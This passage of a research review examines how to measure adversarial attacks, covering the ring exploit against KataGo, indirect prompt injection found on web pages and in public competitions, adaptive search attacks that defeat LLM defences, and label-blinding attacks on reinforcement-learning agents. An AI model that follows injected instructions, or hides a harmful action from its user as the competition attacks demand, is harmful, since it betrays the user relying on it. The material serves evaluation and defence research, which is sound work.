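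These were research detectors, and the criminals may not have known about them. A missing logo could be deliberate or careless. Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, and both visible changes and optimised disturbances could defeat the detectors. Optimised attacks would therefore have been possible, but the attackers often didn't need them.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same 9,000 pages as a sign that attackers use their knowledge of phishing to adapt to machine learning. This is compatible with the finding that they don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks by real intruders into computer networks, but it cites Apruzzese and adds no new observations.

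The popularity of a simple attack doesn't show that it is close to the best one. An attacker who steals enough passwords with a recoloured logo has no reason to look for anything better.

### An expensive search for a pattern people can play

A long search can also produce a simple attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent could only play legal moves, unlike the attackers who edited board positions. It had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

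The first version of the attack made KataGo end the game too early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without tree search. Training it took 20.4 days on one V100 GPU, which was 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this method and trained the attacker again.

The second version lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. Against the unpatched program with ten million simulations, it won 72 per cent. The attacker was not a good Go player and lost to amateurs.

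This training used less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, or up to about six years on a single V100. Once human experts had learned the pattern, they could consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. They needed no access to the network, no queries and no training. Someone who saw only those games might underestimate how hard the attack was to find.

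In one condition, the attack won all 1,048 games, which comes close to showing that it is the best possible attack if the goal is simply to win. At ten million simulations, the attacker lost more than a quarter of its games, and nobody knows whether another attack would have won them.

KataGo's developer began training the program on examples of the ring attack in December 2022. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against it. They also hardened a copy of KataGo over nine rounds, alternately improving the attacker and the victim.

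| Hardened victim | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

Because of the hardening, the attackers won less often than against the 2022 program, especially when KataGo searched deeply. But finding a new attack still took much less computing than training the victim, less than 5 per cent as much for the long-ring attacker and 6 per cent for the one that exploited the two-stone gift.

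Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can easily defend against all of them, but training KataGo on some rings didn't protect it against others. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it too lost to ring attacks. Human experts can also carry out the newer attacks. Testing the updated KataGo against only the original pattern would have made it look perfectly safe.

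### Instructions hidden in web pages

Many agents now consist of a language model that reads emails, files or web pages and acts through software tools. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. The attacker can do this without access to the model.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for indirect prompt injections and found 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million addresses. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. Nearly all the injections simply told the model to abandon its task.

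Many of the people who wrote these instructions were not attackers in the usual sense. About 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content and about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, while about 1,500 were meant to influence what a model would report about someone's reputation. On the ordinary web pages in the main search, four-fifths of the instructions came from the site's own operator.

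Khodayari and colleagues tested these attacks on 13 models in 5,200 trials. At most 8 per cent worked, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

The search may make these attacks seem simpler than they are, because it looked for 3,963 known phrases and would have missed an injection that read like an ordinary business note. The trials measure only how often the model followed the injected instructions, and nobody knows how many agents had read these pages or what they did.

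### Public competitions

Competitions record failures as well as successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. When counted by user session instead of by attempt, the success rate was 27.1 per cent for indirect injections and 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent.

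The average attempt was far weaker than the best ones. When the organisers ran a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100 per cent for most models within ten queries. These attacks also worked on models that were not included in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with stricter rules. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

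Although only a small share of attempts succeeded, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

One participant's template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes to the wording. Using it takes little skill, like playing the ring pattern against KataGo. But it came out of a competition with hundreds of people and $40,000 in prizes, which was a large search.

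Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A simple attack that does well against a weak substitute may fail completely against a stronger target.

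Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, the rates are averages over people of very different skill, who chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. A better attacker with the same information could exceed these rates.

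### Fixed attacks, automated search and people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. The original papers for most of these had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences.

For defences against prompt injection, they compared a fixed attack template with an automated search. In the search, one language model proposed new wordings, another rated the results, and the next round built on the best candidates. The search used up to 800 queries per task. The table gives the attack success rates for two models with no defence and with three of the defences.

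| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task a second time and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. Against the search, Spotlighting and PIGuard gave this model some protection, and MELON gave it very little. Successful searches were usually quick, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries for every combination of model and defence.

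The successful attacks were still fairly simple. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them, only familiar tricks fitted to the task and the defence. The search needed no gradient methods, which they consider unreliable for attacking language models. A short piece of ordinary text can therefore be an optimised attack, and a reader can't tell from the text how much work went into finding it.

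They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the participants attacked. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded. This comparison favours the participants because it compares the combined efforts of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

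The competition's results also depend on who takes part and how hard they try. Participants succeeded more often against five of six models with the PromptGuard filter in place than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. The filter blocks some attacks, so it is unlikely to have made the models easier to attack. Differences in the participants' skill or persistence are a more plausible explanation.

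### Trained attackers in 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an attacker, GPT-Red, that found more working attacks than the human participants in scenarios from the competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues, so the human success rates were not an upper limit. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained it by reinforcement learning against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

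GPT-Red could change only a single tool's response or a few unprotected files, but it could test its attacks on the victim a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes saw everything the victim had done and the probabilities the victim had assigned to its words. Few outsiders would have this much information. Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-Red against real-world products, including an AI-run vending machine.

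In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used feedback from the victim's behaviour to revise its attempts than when it made independent attempts with the same number of queries. A developer who tests an agent with a list of ready-made attacks leaves out this feedback.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a performance gap between attackers trained by reinforcement learning and those that only search, and tries to close it with a search that learns from earlier attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that testing with even an adaptive attacker can overstate a victim's robustness if the attacker never tries some types of injection.

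The gap in success rate between a simple attack and a search can also change from one version of a model to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested attempts to obtain harmful answers rather than to hijack an agent. Against Claude Fable 5, the simplest method, a single request reworded to be more persuasive, succeeded 0.42 per cent of the time, while a search that branched out from promising attempts succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. Against Fable 5.1, the single request succeeded 7.63 per cent of the time, within about one percentage point of the search. Disguising the words of a request, another simple method, worked in at most 0.2 per cent of cases over campaigns of 50,000 attempts.

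## How to judge a rule that works in some settings and fails in others

In Cookie World, an attacker who hid the button press once caused no failures, while one who hid it every time made every agent fail, so a single success rate can't summarize the rule. How well the rule does also depends on how much the attacker wants to avoid detection, which is easy to overlook when one formula combines damage and detection.

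### Damage against detection

Nodari's impact score is such a formula:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{a\sqrt{F}}{T + a}.$$

Here $F$ is the failure rate and $T$ the tampering rate, both between 0 and 1. A smaller value of the constant $a$ means a heavier penalty for tampering. Nodari chose $a = 0.5$ on the admittedly arbitrary assumption that a defender has a 50 per cent chance of detecting an attacker who alters 20 per cent of the labels.

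Squaring the score gives $F \times \left(\frac{a}{T+a}\right)^2$ and doesn't change how the attacks rank. With $a = 0.5$ and $T = 0.2$, the second factor is 0.51, so it can be read as the chance of escaping detection. Under that reading, the score ranks attacks by the chance that the victim fails and the defender doesn't notice.

The table recalculates the score of four attacks on the one regular Keys World agent for different values of $a$.

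| Attack | Failures | Labels altered | $a=0.1$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-blinding, first stream | 66.4% | 0.19% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Edge-blinding, all instances | 100% | 63.93% | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Random blinding | 59.1% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Event-blinding, 30% trigger chance | 99.1% | 87.04% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

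The first-stream attack beats the all-instances attack until $a$ exceeds about 2.8. At that value, a defender would have less than a 50 per cent chance of catching even an attacker who altered every label. Almost any attacker who wants to avoid detection should therefore prefer the first-stream attack, provided its failure rate does not rise with more agents.

The ranking of random blinding and event-blinding is much less robust. Random blinding scores higher at $a = 0.5$, but event-blinding overtakes it at about $a = 0.76$. At the first value, the defender has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the attack when the attacker alters about 21 per cent of the labels. At the second, the attacker can alter 31 per cent before the chance of detection reaches 50 per cent. Nodari didn't test a detector, so the thesis gives no evidence for one assumption over the other.

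The tampering rate is also a crude measure of how visible an attack is. One hidden label is 0.2 per cent of a failed 500-step episode, but almost 3 per cent of a successful 36-step episode in Cookie World. An attack that makes the agent fail therefore looks stealthier than one that doesn't, even if both hide a single label. The kind of label matters too, since a missing room number is much easier to notice than a missing button press.

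A tester can avoid choosing $a$ by reporting the failure rate at each tampering rate. Nodari's results are detailed enough to do this roughly. For the ten reward-shaped Keys World agents, the table gives the highest failure rate each type of attack achieved at or below a given average tampering rate.

| Labels altered, at most | Random blinding | Event-blinding | Edge-blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
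| 1% | 1.16% | none tested | 4.34% |
| 10% | 10.31% | 0.00% | 4.34% |
| 30% | 34.04% | 0.00% | 4.34% |
| 50% | 63.57% | 10.43% | 4.34% |
| 90% | none tested above 50% | 95.24% | 57.29% |

Edge-blinding works best when the attacker can alter very little, and random blinding works best when the attacker can alter 10 to 50 per cent. Event-blinding is best only in the last row, which includes no random attack for comparison.

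*RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, measures the area under a similar curve of the agent's return against the size of the disturbance. The area makes ranking easy, but two curves that cross can have the same area, so testers should publish the curve as well.

### Random noise as a baseline

Zhao and colleagues argued in 2019 that every attack of this kind should have to beat random noise. They used their model of the victim's next moves to craft disturbances with two standard gradient methods, and compared these with random noise of the same overall size. The victims balanced a pole on a cart or played Pong or Space Invaders. In the pole task, the crafted disturbances changed the victim's action more often than noise did. But they didn't lower the score significantly more than noise in any of the three tasks.

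So an attack can change an agent's actions without adding to the damage. A tester who reported only the changed actions would have called the crafted attack better.

The results varied widely over 20 runs, largely because the damage depended on the situation in which the attack began, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the crafted disturbances. The attacker's model was also least reliable once the attack had pushed the victim into unfamiliar situations. The result is therefore better evidence about that particular attack than about crafted attacks in general.

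In other experiments, crafted attacks were far more effective than random noise. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving agent in the TORCS simulator that earned a reward of 571 without interference. With random noise, it earned slightly more, 582 to 604. A crafted disturbance with the same limit on each pixel, calculated from ten images and then reused, cut the reward to 9.

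The advantage of crafted attacks over noise can also depend on how often the attacker acts. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, when attackers disturbed every image, R2-Dreamer scored 0.91 on four control tasks under noise but 0.44 to 0.61 under five kinds of crafted attack. When they disturbed every sixth image, it scored 0.96 under noise and 0.94 to 0.96 under the crafted attacks.

Nodari's ranking passes the noise test in two of the three worlds. For the regular agents, the best event-blinding attack had an impact score of 0.339 in Cookie World, against 0.171 for the best random blinding, and 0.303 in Symbol World, against 0. In Keys World it scored lower than random blinding, 0.363 against 0.384. It also scored lower for the ten reward-shaped Keys World agents, 0.359 against 0.399, and for these agents the order holds until $a$ reaches about 1.1. One likely reason is that random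 blinding sometimes hides events that can't recur.

Noise can also be too weak for a fair comparison. If an attacker may change each number the victim receives by up to $\varepsilon$, noise drawn evenly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ changes it by only $\varepsilon/2$ on average. Noise that adds or subtracts the full $\varepsilon$ at random uses the whole allowance. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks teams of agents, uses this stronger version and gives it the same limits as the crafted attack. Andam and colleagues (2025), who also study teams, tried several kinds of noise and reported the most damaging one at each limit.

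Reversing the ranking while keeping everything else the same is a better check of whether a ranking rule picks good targets than comparing the attack with noise, because the attack may beat noise solely through the way the attacker tampers. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test on the driving agent. The attacker ranked the first 60 images by the variance of the victim's Q-values, calculated one disturbance from a fifth of them, and applied it to all later images. The reward fell to 30 with the highest-variance images but only to 303 with the lowest-variance ones. Using all 60 images lowered it to 27, so the highest-variance fifth was almost as effective as the full set. When the attacker had only ten images to choose from, the highest-variance images still gave a lower reward than the lowest-variance ones (401 versus 572), but using all ten was far more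 effective than either.

### Equal budgets

A mediocre rule can beat a good one if it has a larger budget. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated running robot scored 8,257 without interference. Under one black-box attack, it scored 8,264 when the attacker could change each input by up to 0.005, and 1,498 when the limit was 0.01. Comparing this attack at the lower limit with a rival at the higher one would not show which was better.

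An attacker may also be limited in how many queries it can send to the victim. On the driving agent, an attack that used 14,112 queries per image cut the reward from 571 to 12. Versions that used about 3,500, 2,000 and 1,200 queries per image cut it to 43, 90 and 221. Whether the version with the fewest queries is a good choice depends on how many the attacker can make. To account for this, *SEBA* gives all methods the same limit on the disturbance and reports the queries separately.

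The number of attempts makes an even bigger difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests. The new method succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the older one 31 per cent. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one generated a single answer. Even if each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the 392 was harmful.

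Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. They got at least one successful answer for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had reached 88 per cent with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two evaluations judged the answers differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

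Attacks with the same average success rate on a single attempt can have very different success rates when repeated. Suppose one model always complies with a fifth of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20 per cent chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both have a success rate of 20 per cent for a single attempt. After 49 attempts per request, the first still has a success rate of 20 per cent, but the second reaches almost 100 per cent. Similarly, an attack on an agent that works in one episode in five is much more dangerous if a failed episode can succeed on a later attempt than if the same four-fifths of episodes are always safe.

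### Whether two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities being measured must be comparable, and the tests must measure them accurately. The success rate for one answer and the rate for the best of 392 answers do not meet the first condition.

Inaccurate judges can break the second condition. If an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $p$ of real successes but also counts a share $q$ of real failures as successes, the measured rate is on average

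$$p\alpha + q(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. The judge labels a successful attack as a success with probability $p$ and a failed attack as a success with probability $q$. On the first model's answers, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, which gives a measured success rate of 60 per cent. On the second model's answers, $p = 0.76$ and $q = 0.16$, which gives 46 per cent. The second model looks safer, even though the judge is right 80 per cent of the time for both models. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately for each model and each attack.

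The test cases can also be at fault. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study. They found that answering one would clearly break the provider's rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be harmless. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence of a weakness.

Simulated agents are easier to judge because the program records whether a robot fell over, but testers still have to define failure. With Cookie World's 500-step limit, an agent that would have eaten the cookie at step 501 counts as a failure, just like one that would have stayed in the hallway forever. A longer limit could therefore lower the victim's failure rate under an attack that only delays it, but not under one that traps it.

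### Choosing the best rule after the results are in

Researchers often try several rules and report the best, so luck inflates the result. Suppose five rules each make a victim fail in half of all episodes, and a tester tries each for 20 episodes. On average, the best of the five will appear to cause failures in about 63 per cent of episodes. With 1,000 episodes per rule, the figure drops to about 52 per cent. Running the best-scoring rule again on new episodes removes this error.

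A rule chosen for its results against one set of victims may fail against others, and testing it in new episodes with the same victims won't reveal this. Of the five timing rules for event-blinding, Nodari's first-stream rule had the highest impact score against the regular agents in Cookie World and Symbol World. An attacker who picked it for that reason would have had almost no success against the reward-shaped agents, although the all-instances rule still worked on some of them. Testers who want to know how a rule will do against a new victim should choose it using one set of agents and measure it on another.

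Learned attackers have the same problem with their training settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with six robustness methods, then attacked each agent with 432 versions of the director and actor that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5 per cent of versions against one kind of agent overlapped little with the strongest against another. A tester who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses it on a second will therefore tend to overrate the second agent's robustness.

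The main results come from training 2,328 attackers of three types for each agent, compared with between 30 and about 200 in earlier work. This took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each simulated task. The study also tested whether trying settings at random could save time. Random searches of up to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full search had, but they came closer as the number of settings grew.

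Averaging over so many attackers can hide the most damaging ones. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers had better mean and median results than one that never did. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the agent's worst result, or its average result against the most damaging few per cent of attackers. The percentage chosen can change which method ranks higher. On a simulated two-legged walker, their own training method did better than an older one against the most damaging 1 or 2 per cent of attackers, but worse when they included more.

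Developers can also report only the best of several results. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes running the full set of attacks on several versions of each agent and reporting the version that held up best. Andam and colleagues chose their agents the same way. The chosen version may seem more robust than it is because the attackers' training against it happened to go badly. Training new attackers against that version would show how much of its reported robustness was due to luck.

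### Many episodes, few victims

Episodes with the same victim are not independent evidence about victims in general. The all-instances event-blinding attack made regular Cookie World agents fail in exactly 80 per cent of 10,000 episodes, probably because eight of the ten agents always got stuck. Treating the episodes as independent gives a margin of error below one percentage point. But if the real sample is ten agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of vulnerable agents is about 44 to 97 per cent. With a single agent, as in the regular Keys World tests, the interval is too wide to be useful.

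Small samples of victims are still common. *CIVA* (2026) compares its attack on image-based agents with five others, giving all six the same access and the same limit on the disturbance, but it uses only one trained victim per task and five episodes per attack. Such a test can expose a weakness in that victim, but the ranking of the six attacks may not hold for another agent trained with the same code.

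### Testing across tasks and combining rules

Testing attacks on more tasks usually produces fewer clear winners. Zhang and colleagues tested five attack objectives on four agents and 20 tasks, or 80 agent-task pairs. The objective that lowers the agent's own estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32 pairs, the one that makes its actions more random did so in 28, and one of the other three did so in the remaining 20. The first objective won most often, but another did more damage in 60 per cent of the pairs. A tester who used only the first would have overestimated the agent's robustness in all of those.

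The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two victims. On the simulated walker, Andam and colleagues compared agents trained with their own method and agents trained alongside a director and actor. Under the strongest SA-RL attacker, their own agents kept a return of 2,155 and the others 4,701. Under the strongest Robust SARSA attacker, their own agents kept 3,190 and the others 1,624. Neither ranking is certain, because returns varied greatly and each method had only three trained agents. But a developer who used only one type of attacker would not have seen that the rankings disagreed.

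A simple remedy is to run all the attacks and count the worst result for each victim. By that measure, Andam's agents are ahead by 2,155 to 1,624. *AttackBench* (2024) uses the same idea to judge attacks on image classifiers. It ran 102 attacks with equal limits on computation and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved, over a range of disturbance sizes. An attack scores well only if it stays close to the best across that range.

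The best of 102 attacks may still be far from optimal, especially if they all search in similar ways. A combination of attacks also has a larger budget than any of its members. The larger budget is fair when a developer can restart a simulation as often as necessary, but an attacker may get only one chance against a deployed agent.

### What success and failure prove

One successful attack is enough to prove that a victim has a weakness, even if the rule behind the attack is crude and fails against every other victim. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as this kind of "existence proof", without trying to measure a success rate. The proof requires that the victim would have succeeded without the attack, so Nodari tested only the one regular Keys World agent with a sound policy.

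A failed heuristic attack is much weaker evidence. The Cookie World agents always survived the loss of a single button press, but we can't infer from this whether they would survive an attacker who hides every press.

A failed attack should reassure a developer more if the rule behind it usually succeeds against vulnerable agents. Suppose half of all agents are vulnerable and a rule exposes 30 per cent of the vulnerable ones. If the rule fails, the chance that the agent is vulnerable falls only from 50 to 41 per cent. If the rule exposed 95 per cent of vulnerable agents, a failure would lower the chance to about 5 per cent. Developers rarely know what share of vulnerable agents a rule exposes, but they can estimate it by first running the rule on agents with known weaknesses.

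An attack may also fail because of a bug in its code. *AttackBench* found five bugs in the attacks it tested, and different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results. In 2026, Andam and colleagues reported that a bug in a widely reused program for training and testing robust agents had spread to the programs built on it. A bug that spreads this way can make an agent look safe in several papers.
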